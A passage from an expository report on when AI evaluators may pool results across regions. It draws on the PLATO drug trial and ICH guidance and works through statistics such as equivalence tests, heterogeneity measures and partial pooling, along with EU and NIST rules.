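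The evidence that aspirin dose explains the regional difference is thin. The two American estimates differ by only about twice the standard error of their difference, and analysts found the pattern after searching for one. Krumholz notes that only 280 patients outside the US took high doses, so the other countries provide little confirmation. According to the US label, as reproduced by NDCList, doctors recorded aspirin dose after patients had been assigned to a drug, so patients on high and low doses may have differed in other ways. In *Ticagrelor Compared With Clopidogrel by Geographic Region*, Mahaffey accepts that either chance alone or aspirin could explain the difference, and reports that two independent analyses pointed to aspirin.

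The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) delayed its decision and asked for more analysis. Its reviewer found the aspirin hypothesis "not highly persuasive", and an FDA memo described the American data as consistent with no effect in the US. The agency still approved the drug on 20 July 2011. NEJM's *Ticagrelor (Brilinta) Gains FDA Approval* (2011) reported that the label would say that more than 100 mg of aspirin a day makes the drug less effective. In effect, the FDA accepted the pooled result for American patients and added advice based on an explanation its own reviewer doubted. The FDA's 2020 label still had the aspirin warning in a box at the top, but the heading of the box in the 2024 label mentions only bleeding.

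Brophy and Gelman argue against using either the pooled figure or the American one by itself. The pooled analysis assumed the same underlying risk and the same effect everywhere, which they consider implausible for heart care in 43 countries. A partially pooled analysis gives an average hazard ratio of 0.90, with an interval from 0.72 to 1.10, so the benefit is no longer clear. The fully pooled ratio of 0.84 describes the patients in the trial, about 8% of whom were American. The partially pooled average gives small regions more influence and allows for variation among regions, so it is more useful to a regulator who wants to know about a country outside the trial.

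They also cite later trials that found no benefit, and doubts about the integrity of PLATO's data. One of those trials, the Canadian TC4, is weaker support than it seems. *Focused Update on Randomized Trials in Acute Coronary Syndromes* points out that TC4 took place at a single centre and that its main analysis started from PLATO's North American results, so it doesn't test those results independently. Brophy was also one of TC4's authors.

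Nobody has run a second large American trial, and the question remains open. PLATO casts some doubt on ICH's example of a sensible pool. The trial grouped the United States and Canada as one region, yet the unfavourable result came mainly from the American patients. The trial had only about 400 Canadians, so the difference between the two countries may also have been chance.

### Why companies rarely pool regions

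Companies adopted global trials much faster than pooled regions. PhRMA and EFPIA (2022), trade associations for American and European drug companies, surveyed their members' work in Japan for the year to March 2022. Of 1,043 clinical studies, 83% were global. Companies consulted the Japanese regulator on 315 studies but raised pooled regions for only 8, down from 20 the year before. All 8 proposed regions were geographical, mostly East Asia or Asia. The regulator accepted one, and for five it suggested Method 1 or Method 2 from 2007 instead.

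Refusals can't be the main reason, since in 249 cases the company hadn't discussed pooling internally. Respondents said they would consider pooling if there were guidance for each disease, published examples and more accumulated data. So companies are waiting for precedents, but few will appear until some companies try pooling. National rules are another obstacle. EFPIA (2021) complains that some authorities still insist on local patients, and that attempts to pool Japan, South Korea and China have been difficult. Its members would save money if regulators asked for fewer local patients, so it isn't neutral on how many are needed. *Variation in Patient Profiles and Outcomes in US and Non-US Subgroups* reports that the FDA also increasingly asks for a certain proportion of American patients in major trials.

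China's regulator, universities and drug companies have tried to supply the missing guidance in a jointly written *Bluebook*, which Zhu and Hou described in 2025. It tells companies to collect evidence from medical literature, databases and local doctors on factors that might change a drug's effect, and then to test those factors in early trials and models of how the body handles the drug. Companies should define pools by the factors they confirm. If they can't identify any, they may pool by geography. Zhu and Hou consider East Asia a reasonable pool if its populations are consistent with one another, but say that China may need separate attention if the populations differ in ways that matter.

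That fallback is weak because a company pools by geography when it doesn't know which factors change the effect, so it can't show that China, Japan and South Korea are alike in them. Zhu and Hou, one of whom works for the drug company Lilly, acknowledge that some of these factors are discovered only after the main trial. The evidence that would justify a pool is therefore often unavailable when the company has to define it, which seems to explain slow uptake in part, along with unfamiliarity with the guideline.

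### Pooling an effect and pooling a rate

All these rules apply to treatment effects, but most regional figures for AI systems are absolute rates, such as the share of replies that are correct or harmful. This difference matters a lot for pooling.

If a trial assigns patients to arms separately within each region, analysts can compare the arms within each region, such as Japanese patients with other Japanese patients, and then average the differences across regions. Anything that shifts outcomes equally in both arms, such as older patients or slower ambulances, cancels out of these differences, but it would remain in a rate measured without a comparison arm.

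The chatbot update in North and South, which added 2 points in English and 4 in other languages, shows how much this can help. Suppose the developer had run both versions on the same current requests, of which 90% were in English in North and 40% in South.

| | North | South | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate of the new version | 90.2% | 81.2% | 9.0 points |
| Gain over the old version | 2.2 points | 3.2 points | 1.0 point |

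The pooled gain lies between 2.2 and 3.2 points whatever weights the developer gives the two regions, but the pooled success rate can range from 81.2% to 90.2%.

Effects are not always this stable. If the update had helped in English but done harm in other languages, as in the earlier example of standardisation, North could have gained while South lost, and a pooled gain would hide the loss. In PLATO, the effect changed direction in the US, although the rate of events on clopidogrel was only about 2 points lower there than overall. Stability also depends on whether the effect is measured as a ratio or a difference. A drug that cuts every patient's risk by 16% has the same relative effect everywhere, but it prevents 1.9 events per 100 patients where the usual risk is 12% and 0.8 where it is 5%.

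Some measurement errors cancel in the same way. ICH warns that patients in some cultures report side effects more readily than in others. If true rates are 10% on a drug and 5% on a placebo, and patients in one region report only half of their side effects, the trial there will show 5% and 2.5%. Both rates are too low, but their ratio is still correct because patients in both arms report the same share of their side effects. In the Japanese chatbot tests, the automatic judge missed a larger share of unacceptable replies from one model than from the other, which raised the ratio between the two models' unacceptable replies from 2.7 to 3.7.

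A regulator who wants to know how often a chatbot harms people in South needs a rate, and an effect can't replace it. A drug trial wouldn't provide that rate either. PLATO's 11.7% describes patients who met the trial's entry rules and agreed to take part, so it doesn't give the rate of such events among heart patients in Japan or Brazil. Companies choose trial patients mainly to compare the arms fairly. Reporting an absolute rate is more demanding because the sample must resemble the region's users.

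Drug trials also keep more conditions constant than chatbot tests do. ICH expects one protocol, the same doses in all regions unless there is good evidence for a difference, and the same training for staff. The drug doesn't change during the trial, but a developer may replace a chatbot's model during a test, and users may learn new ways to phrase requests, bring harder tasks or leave. If users are randomly assigned to two versions running side by side, a change in the users affects both arms, and the comparison remains fair for whoever is using the system at the time. If the developer updates one version during the test, the effect does not cancel out, because that arm's result becomes an average over two different systems.

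The Arena votes discussed earlier give some direct evidence for this, because judgments of which reply was better changed less than judgments that both were bad.

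## When to report a pooled figure for an AI system

After the update, North scores 90.2% and South 81.2%, and a developer could publish 85.7% for the two together. The developer first has to decide whether to average over requests, users or residents, because each gives a different figure. It also has to find out whether North and South are alike enough for one figure to guide decisions in both, because even a correctly computed average can be useless for a decision in one region.

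### Choosing the weights

Suppose that each region sends half of the messages, but South has 60% of the users and 80% of the residents.

| Weighted by | North | South | Pooled score | What the score describes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messages | 50% | 50% | 85.7% | The average request |
| Users | 40% | 60% | 84.8% | Roughly, the average user |
| Residents | 20% | 80% | 83.0% | The average resident, if non-users would fare as users do |
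| Region | 50% | 50% | 85.7% | The average region |

Message weights and equal weights agree here only because the two regions happen to send the same number of messages.

Message weights are right for counting failures, since the pooled failure rate times total traffic gives the number of failed requests, but heavy users dominate the result. User weights correct for this between regions but not within them, so an evaluator who wants the average person's experience must also compute each person's success rate before averaging. Resident weights suit a government or charity that hopes to reach everyone, and they can differ greatly from traffic, as India's small share of Claude's use showed. Equal weights give Iceland as much influence as India, which makes sense mainly when the question is about regions themselves, such as how many of them a system works well in.

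One formula covers a whole range of these choices. Blasi, Anastasopoulos and Neubig (2021), in *Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance across the World's Languages*, measured how well language software serves the world's roughly 6,500 languages. They define the utility $u_l$ of a system in language $l$ as its performance divided by the best possible performance, and the demand for that language as

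$$d_l^{(\tau)} = \frac{n_l^{\tau}}{\sum_{l'} n_{l'}^{\tau}},$$

where $n_l$ is the number of speakers. The global utility is then

$$M_\tau = \sum_l d_l^{(\tau)}\,u_l.$$

Each language counts in proportion to its number of speakers when $\tau = 1$, and all languages count equally when $\tau = 0$. Values in between are compromises between these two weightings.

For example, if three languages have 100 million, 25 million and 1 million speakers and utilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.3, the weighted sum with $\tau = 1$ is (90 + 17.5 + 0.3)/126 = 0.86. With $\tau = 0.5$, the square roots 10, 5 and 1 replace the numbers of speakers, and the result is (9 + 3.5 + 0.3)/16 = 0.80. With $\tau = 0$, the languages have equal weight, and the result is 1.9/3 = 0.63.

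The exponent also determines which language a developer should improve first. Bringing a language up to perfect performance raises the total by its weight times its shortfall. The largest language offers the biggest gain when $\tau = 1$, the middle one when $\tau = 0.5$, and the smallest when $\tau = 0$. Blasi and colleagues found the same shift in real data. Weighting by speakers favoured Mandarin, Hindi and Spanish. An intermediate weighting favoured large but badly served languages such as Amharic, Bengali and Yoruba, and more equal weights favoured small ones such as North Sami and Warlpiri.

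Blasi and colleagues found that most of the tasks they examined scored much better when weighted by speakers than when weighted by language. Some of that gap exists because many languages had no tests. The question-answering benchmarks covered at most 17 languages, so even perfect scores in all of them would give a language-weighted figure of about 0.003 if the other languages counted as zero. The data also predate today's chatbots. When the best possible performance is unknown, Blasi and colleagues calculate a language's utility by dividing its score by that of the best language, so an improvement in the best language lowers the utility of every other. If the best score rises from 0.8 to 0.9, the utility of a language that still scores 0.6 drops from 0.75 to 0.67, although nothing has changed for its speakers.

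Results can also differ between regions that share a language. In the question-answering data, utility was about 10% lower for speakers of coastal Swahili in Tanzania than for Swahili speakers in Kenya, a difference that any single figure for Swahili would hide.

*GlobalBench* (2023), which tracks progress in language software, gives both the speaker-weighted and the language-weighted averages, so readers don't have to accept one exponent. It uses the best score from any submitted system in each language, so its results describe the state of the field and may not match any one product. It also reports the Gini coefficient as a measure of equality, which *Evaluating the Diversity, Equity and Inclusion of NLP Technology* (2022) applies to Indian languages. The coefficient is 0 when all languages have the same performance and approaches 1 when a single language has all of it. For the three invented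 languages it is 0.21. If the system's scores fell to 0.3 in all three, the coefficient would fall to 0, so equality is worth reporting only alongside an average.

### The worst region

Some evaluators would rather know how the system performs in its worst region. The lowest regional score can reveal poor performance in a small region, which would barely affect an average weighted by messages or residents. It is useful for checking a promise that the system will meet a certain standard in every region.

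The main problem with reporting the lowest regional score is that chance tends to make it too low. Suppose a system succeeds on exactly 85% of requests in each of 20 regions and an evaluator marks 200 replies from each. The lowest of the 20 scores will be about 80% on average, and adding more regions lowers it further. When sample sizes differ, the region with the fewest replies tends to come last or first, because its score varies most by chance. An evaluator who reports the worst region should therefore give an uncertainty interval for its score and test the region again with new requests before acting on the result. The lowest score also doesn't reflect changes in the other regions, so it stays the same when an update improves 19 regions but not the worst one.

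### Conditions for pooling

A pooled figure can guide decisions in every region that it covers if five conditions hold:

- Every region used the same version of the system, including its filters and settings.
- The measurement is valid in each region.
- Within each stratum, the regions' results differ by less than a margin that the evaluator fixed before seeing them.
- The evaluator states the weights.
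- The result would lead to the same decision in every region.

A pooled figure used only to count failures worldwide needs just valid measurement and stated weights, because nobody will apply it to a particular region.

Developers often break the version condition unintentionally when they release an update country by country or give paying customers a stronger model. The pooled figure then averages results from two systems in proportions that nobody chose.

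Valid measurement is harder to check. The network of government institutes behind the multilingual tests, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* in July 2026. It recommends using the same scoring criteria, rubrics and graders for everything an evaluator compares. Using the same grader isn't sufficient for regional results, because the one in the multilingual tests disagreed with people far more often in Japanese than in Malay. The network also recommends checking automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample. For a regional result, that sample has to be large enough in each language, since a mostly English sample would show good agreement overall even if agreement were poor in another language.

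Records from live use raise further problems. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) discusses the crash reports that American regulators collect from companies with self-driving cars. Companies differ in how much they learn about their crashes, several reports may describe one crash, and the reports don't include the miles driven. Lin and colleagues argue that anyone who plans to compare such records should first state what the comparison claims, how many opportunities there were for the event to occur, the conditions of use and how the events came to be recorded. This is a position paper with no new measurements, but its argument applies readily to regional comparisons of AI systems. If users in North reported 40 harmful replies and users in South reported 10, the counts would mean little without the number of requests in each region and some assurance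 that South's users could find the report button in their own language.

It matters whether the regions lead to the same decision, because even a small gap between their scores can straddle a threshold, while a large one may not. If a buyer requires 70%, North and South both pass, and the 9-point gap between them doesn't affect the purchase. If the buyer requires 84%, North passes and South fails, and a buyer who relied on the pooled 85.7% would wrongly approve the system for South.

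### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

Evaluators often pool two regions after a test finds no significant difference between them. But a small test will seldom detect even a large difference.

Suppose an evaluator marks 200 replies in each of two regions and finds 85% success in both. The standard error of the gap is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\times 0.85\times 0.15}{200}} \approx 0.036,$$

so the 95% interval runs about 7 points either way. The data are compatible with equal regions and also with a region that fails on 12% of requests while the other fails on 18%. If the true gap were 5 points, a test of this size would call it significant only 29% of the time.

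That calculation treats all replies as independent. If the 200 replies come from 40 people who sent five requests each, and replies to the same person have a correlation of 0.2, the interval widens to more than 9 points either way.

An *equivalence test* assumes that the regions differ until the data show otherwise. The evaluator fixes a margin in advance, such as 3 points, and treats the regions as alike only if the whole interval for the gap lies inside it. With a 3-point margin and an observed gap of exactly zero, this takes about 1,090 replies per region. Observed gaps are rarely zero, so an evaluator who wants an 80% chance of passing when the regions are equal needs about 3,000 per region. The third condition applies to each stratum, which multiplies the number of replies needed.

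The right margin depends on how much a difference would matter. Three percentage points may be negligible for a chatbot that suggests recipes. But if harmful replies occur at a rate of 1% in one region, the same margin would allow a rate of 4% in another, which is four times as high. An evaluator who sets the margin after seeing the results can always find one that the regions meet. ICH wants drug companies to define their pools in the trial protocol for the same reason.

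### Measuring how much regions differ

Testing every pair of regions is unwieldy when there are many. An evaluator can instead describe the spread of all the regional results at once, using the same statistics as analysts who combine medical studies. *Heterogeneity* is real variation between regions, beyond what sampling error would produce.

Let $S_r$ be a region's score, $e_r$ its standard error, and $\bar S$ the average of the regions weighted by $1/e_r^2$. *Cochran's Q* adds up the squared distances from the average, each measured in standard errors:

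$$Q = \sum_r \frac{(S_r-\bar S)^2}{e_r^2}.$$

If all $k$ regions have the same true score, Q will be about $k-1$ on average. Suppose five regions score 90, 86, 86, 82 and 81%, each with a standard error of about 2 points (roughly 320 replies per region). The average is 85 and the squared distances from it add up to 52. Dividing by the squared standard error, 4, gives a Q of 13. If the true scores were equal, Q would be that high only about 1% of the time.

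*I-squared* is the share of the observed variation that sampling error doesn't explain:

$$I^2 = \frac{Q-(k-1)}{Q} = \frac{13-4}{13} \approx 69\%.$$

Analysts set I-squared to zero when Q is below $k-1$. I-squared depends heavily on the number of replies per region, so it doesn't measure the size of the differences between regions, although people often read it that way. If the true scores vary across regions with a standard deviation of 3 points, I-squared will be around 36% with 80 replies per region, 69% with 320 and 90% with 1,280, even though the regions differ by the same amount in each case.

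The *between-region standard deviation*, $\sigma_b$, measures how much the regions' true scores vary. When the standard errors are equal, its square is the variance of the observed scores minus the sampling variance. In the example, the square is 52/4 − 2² = 9, so $\sigma_b$ is 3 points.

A *prediction interval* shows what this means for a region that the evaluator hasn't tested:

$$\bar S \pm t_{k-2}\sqrt{\sigma_b^2 + e_{\bar S}^2},$$

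where $e_{\bar S}$ is the standard error of the average and $t_{k-2}$ comes from Student's t distribution, which allows for the small number of regions. Here $e_{\bar S}$ is 1.6 and $t_3$ is 3.18, so the interval runs from about 74% to 96%. The ordinary 95% interval for the average runs only from 82% to 88%. A company about to launch in a sixth country needs the wide interval, and even that assumes that the new country resembles the five already tested.

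None of these statistics can make up for a small sample. With five regions, 80 replies each and true scores that vary by 3 points, Q would reach significance only about a fifth of the time. ICH warns of the same weakness in interaction tests. The evaluator should also compute the statistics within each stratum, because the overall scores of North and South would show a lot of heterogeneity that comes entirely from the mix of languages.

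### Partial pooling

Between one figure for all regions and a separate figure for each lies *partial pooling*, which Petrova and colleagues used for groups of voters and Brophy and Gelman for the countries in PLATO. It combines each region's own result with the average of all regions:

$$\hat S_r = B_r S_r + (1-B_r)\,\bar S, \qquad B_r = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b^2+e_r^2}.$$

A region with many replies has a small $e_r$, so $B_r$ is close to 1 and the region's estimate stays close to its own score. With few replies, the estimate moves towards the average. If the regions hardly differ, $\sigma_b$ is small and all their estimates move towards the average.

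Suppose a region scores 70% while the overall average is 85% and $\sigma_b$ is 3 points.

| Replies in the region | Sampling variance | Weight on its own result | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 21 | 30% | 80.5% |
| 500 | 4.2 | 68% | 74.8% |
| 2,500 | 0.84 | 91% | 71.3% |

With 100 replies, the variance is 70 × 30/100 = 21 in squared percentage points, and the weight is 9/(9 + 21) = 0.30. The estimate is 0.30 × 70 + 0.70 × 85 = 80.5.

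Partial pooling reduces error on average. For ordinary regions with 100 replies each, the raw score is typically off by 3.6 points, the overall average by 3, and the partially pooled score by about 2.3. Published league tables would also change less from one quarter to the next.

The method can be badly wrong about a region that really is different. Suppose the score of 70% is correct because someone mistranslated a menu and the system now misreads nearly a fifth of the requests there. The estimate of 80.5% is then more than 10 points too high, and its 95% interval, from about 76% to 85%, excludes the true score. The error comes from assuming that regional differences follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 points. Under that assumption, a true score 15 points below average is practically impossible, so most of the shortfall is treated as chance, but a fault like a mistranslated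 menu can lower a region's score by far more than the curve predicts.

Evaluators can also use the same assumption to identify results that need checking. Sampling error and real variation together should give such a region's result a standard deviation of $\sqrt{9+21}$, or 5.5 points. A result 15 points below average is 2.7 standard deviations away, and a gap that large in either direction should occur about 6 times in 1,000. An evaluator can decide beforehand to run new tests in any region more than 2.5 standard deviations from the average, and can publish the raw score next to the estimate in all cases. Another 400 replies would usually be enough to show whether the gap is real.

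Pulling each region's estimate towards the score predicted by its own mix of requests also helps. If 70% of the region's requests are in languages other than English, North's stratum scores give a prediction of 0.3 × 92 + 0.7 × 74 = 79.4%, and with the same weights as before the estimate becomes 76.6%. In practice, evaluators would have to re-estimate $\sigma_b$, because adjusting for mix usually leaves less variation between regions.

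The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) now promotes models of this family. It introduced its report AI 800-3 in February 2026 in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*. In the report, NIST recommends that evaluators say which of two quantities they estimate. *Benchmark accuracy* is performance on the exact questions in the test. *Generalized accuracy* is performance on the wider population of similar questions, and its interval is wider because it allows for the evaluator having drawn other questions. Two systems can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Regional claims are nearly always about generalized accuracy, since users in South won't send the exact questions in the test.

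NIST used data from 22 language models on three benchmarks, one of them multilingual, to demonstrate *generalized linear mixed models*. These are regression models that treat some effects, such as the difficulty of each question, as draws from a common distribution. The mixed models gave estimates of generalized accuracy similar to those from a simple average, with narrower intervals, but they require more assumptions. They also split the variation in scores into differences between questions and inconsistency on the same question. The language models averaged about 83% on two sets of reasoning tasks, but results varied more between questions on word problems about tables, and more between attempts at the same question on logical fallacies. For the word problems, an evaluator would learn more from adding new questions than from repeating the old ones. NIST's examples don't include regions,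 but an evaluator can add region as another effect drawn from a common distribution, which amounts to partial pooling.

### Rare harms

Partial pooling helps little when the evaluator sees no failures. If the true rate of harmful replies is $p$, the chance of finding none in $n$ independent replies is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $p$ gives a 95% upper bound on $p$ of about $3/n$.

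Finding no harmful replies among 3,000 puts an upper bound of about 0.1% on the pooled rate. For a region that supplied 100 of those replies, the bound is about 3%, thirty times as high. Suppose 2% of replies in that region are harmful and none are elsewhere. The evaluator would still have a 13% chance of finding no harmful replies among the region's 100. The pooled rate would be about 0.07%, so the published bound of 0.1% would be correct despite the much higher rate in that region.

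Using other regions' data to narrow the bound for a small region requires an estimate of how much regions differ, and counts that are all zero give almost no information about that. Any narrowing would therefore come from the analyst's assumption about those differences. Bounding the rate at 0.1% separately in each of 30 regions takes about 90,000 replies in total.

Grader errors loosen the bounds further. If the grader catches only half of the harmful replies, as the judge did for one model in Japanese, the bound doubles to about $6/n$, or 6% for the region with 100 replies. Lin and colleagues mention the same difficulty for self-driving cars, where demonstrating a difference in severe outcomes takes hundreds of millions of miles of driving. A chatbot evaluator can get around it by testing the system in each region with requests that make harm more likely. If one such request in 20 draws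 a harmful reply, 200 requests per region will yield about 10 failures in each. Evaluators can use these results to see where the system's defences are weaker, but to estimate a rate for ordinary users they also need to know how often such requests occur in each region.

### Rankings and AUC

Averaging regional rankings can put models in a different order from ranking their pooled scores. Suppose three models have these success rates in two regions of equal weight.

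| Model | First region | Second region | Pooled score | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 60% | 77.5% | 2 |
| B | 60% | 95% | 77.5% | 2 |
| C | 90% | 90% | 90.0% | 2 |

Model C leads the pooled ranking by 12.5 points but isn't first in either region. Averaging the ranks produces a three-way tie, because ranks don't show the size of the gaps between scores. A buyer in the first region should choose A, and a buyer who needs one model for both regions should choose C.

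In a pooled ranking built from votes, the regional mix of voters can also differ from one pair of systems to another. For example, most comparisons of A with B may come from the first region and most comparisons of B with C from the second. Weighting the votes for each pair to the same regional shares removes this difference, provided that every pair has votes in every region.

*AUC*, the area under a curve that plots a filter's hits against its false alarms, creates a problem of its own. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen harmful reply gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen harmless one. In a pooled sample the two replies may come from different regions. If $a_r$ is the share of harmful replies that come from region $r$ and $b_q$ the share of harmless replies that come from region $q$, then

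$$\text{AUC}_{\text{pooled}} = \sum_r\sum_q a_r\,b_q\,\text{AUC}_{rq}.$$

The terms with $r \neq q$ compare replies across regions, and no regional AUC contains them.

Suppose a filter has an AUC of 0.90 in both North and South, but gives replies from South higher risk scores than similar replies from North. A harmful reply from North then outscores a harmless one from South half the time, while a harmful reply from South outscores a harmless one from North 99% of the time. If each region supplies half of the harmful replies and half of the harmless ones, the pooled AUC is (0.90 + 0.90 + 0.50 + 0.99)/4 = 0.82, lower than in either region. If South supplies 90% of the harmful replies and North 90% of the harmless ones, the pooled AUC is 0.97, higher than in either region, because it partly measures how well the scores separate the two regions.

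One threshold for both regions would block far more harmless replies in South. This is a real defect, and only the low figure reflects it. For each region, an evaluator should report the AUC and the false-alarm rate at the threshold in use.

### What official rules ask for

The EU's AI Act has the most direct rule on geography, but it applies only to systems the Act classes as high-risk. These include AI for recruitment, credit decisions and education, and AI in products such as medical devices. A general chatbot isn't covered merely because many people use it. Paragraph 4 of the European Commission's *Article 10* (as amended to 27 July 2026) requires training, validation and testing data to take account of the particular geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which the system will be used, as far as the system's purpose requires it. Paragraph 3 requires the data to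 be sufficiently representative and allows developers to combine data sets to achieve this.

Article 10 doesn't name a geographic unit or forbid pooling. On a plain reading, a company that sells a recruitment tool in Finland and Portugal could test it on one combined data set, if that set covers what is particular to each country. Under the European Commission's *Article 42*, a system trained and tested on data reflecting its setting is presumed to meet paragraph 4 of Article 10. The European Commission's *Annex IV*, in its wording before the July amendment, separately requires the company to report the overall expected accuracy and the accuracy for the specific groups of people it intends the system for. This comes close to requiring both stratified and pooled figures, although the groups need not be regional.

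None of these duties applies yet. They start on 2 December 2027 for the listed high-risk uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that lawmakers set fixed dates that do not depend on the technical standards, which are late. Systems already on the market by then generally come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, so an existing tool could remain exempt from Article 10 for years.

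The Act leaves the choice of groups to the company. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) argue in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* that this choice is a value judgement, as are the choices of metric and passing mark. Their example is software that detects melanoma, a skin cancer. Melanoma is so rare that a program that always answered "no melanoma" would be right almost every time. It would also look more accurate in regions where melanoma is rarer. Anyone who prefers a metric other than accuracy has to decide how bad a missed cancer is compared with a needless examination.

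Testing every stratum takes too many cases to be practical. Two sexes, five ethnic groups, four age bands and two diagnoses make 80 combinations, which at 1,000 cases each would take 80,000 images. Developers therefore often match the totals for each trait separately. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues warn that this can give poor estimates for people who belong to two groups at once, such as Black women. They also ask whether every relevant group should have to reach the passing mark or only the population as a whole.

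Evidence can settle part of this. If results don't differ by age, an evaluator loses little by leaving age out, and Westergaard's advice to keep dividing until the answer stops changing applies here too. But before anyone can check, someone has to choose which traits to record and which groups are worth the cost of enough tests. A developer that tests South in English and the region's largest other language, but not in Tamil, has decided it doesn't need to know how the system fails Tamil speakers. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect the coming European standards to prescribe procedures and leave such decisions to companies. They want companies to document their reasons so that a regulator can dispute them.

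American guidance is voluntary and focuses more on statistics. NIST took comments until 31 March 2026 on a draft of AI 800-2, which sets out practices for automated tests of language models. ExecutiveGov, a trade news site, reports that the draft recommends that evaluators give confidence intervals or standard errors and avoid claims beyond what a benchmark covers. The international network's document builds on that draft but does not cover interpreting results or testing safeguards and AI agents. AI evaluation still seems to have no counterpart to ICH E17 that sets out when evaluators may pool regions.

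### North and South in one table

Suppose the developer tests 1,000 requests in each language stratum in each region after the update, having set a margin of 4 points beforehand. The regions' scores match within each stratum. The 95% interval for the gap between regions extends 2.4 points either side of zero in English and 3.8 points in other languages, so both intervals fall within the margin, though the one for other languages does so only narrowly. With a margin of 3 points, the developer could have pooled the English results but would have needed more tests in other languages to pool those too.

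A results table could then look like this, with scores in per cent and 95% intervals.

| | North | South | Both regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| English (1,000 replies per region) | 92.0 ± 1.7 | 92.0 ± 1.7 | 92.0 ± 1.2 |
| Other languages (1,000 replies per region) | 74.0 ± 2.7 | 74.0 ± 2.7 | 74.0 ± 1.9 |
| Current mix (English/other) | 90/10 | 40/60 | 65/35 |
| Score with each region's own mix | 90.2 ± 1.5 | 81.2 ± 1.8 | 85.7 ± 1.0 |
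| The same before the update | 88.0 | 86.0 | 87.6 |
| Score standardised to a 65/35 mix | 85.7 ± 1.4 | 85.7 ± 1.4 | 85.7 ± 1.0 |
| The same before the update | 83.0 | 83.0 | 83.0 |

The last column weights regions by number of messages. A note under the table should give this weighting, the system version, the test dates and how often people agreed with the grader in each language. The two pooled scores after the update are the same because 65/35 is the current mix of all traffic.

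The raw pooled score fell by 1.9 points, but with the mix held at 65/35, the score rose by 2.7 points in both regions. A developer deciding whether to keep the update should use the standardised rows or the results for the two strata. People in South still need their own region's score, 81.2%.

Pooling the strata also makes that local figure more precise. If the developer weights the pooled scores for English and other languages by South's own mix of users, the estimate stays at 81.2%, but its interval narrows from ±1.8 points to ±1.2 because the scores now include North's test data.
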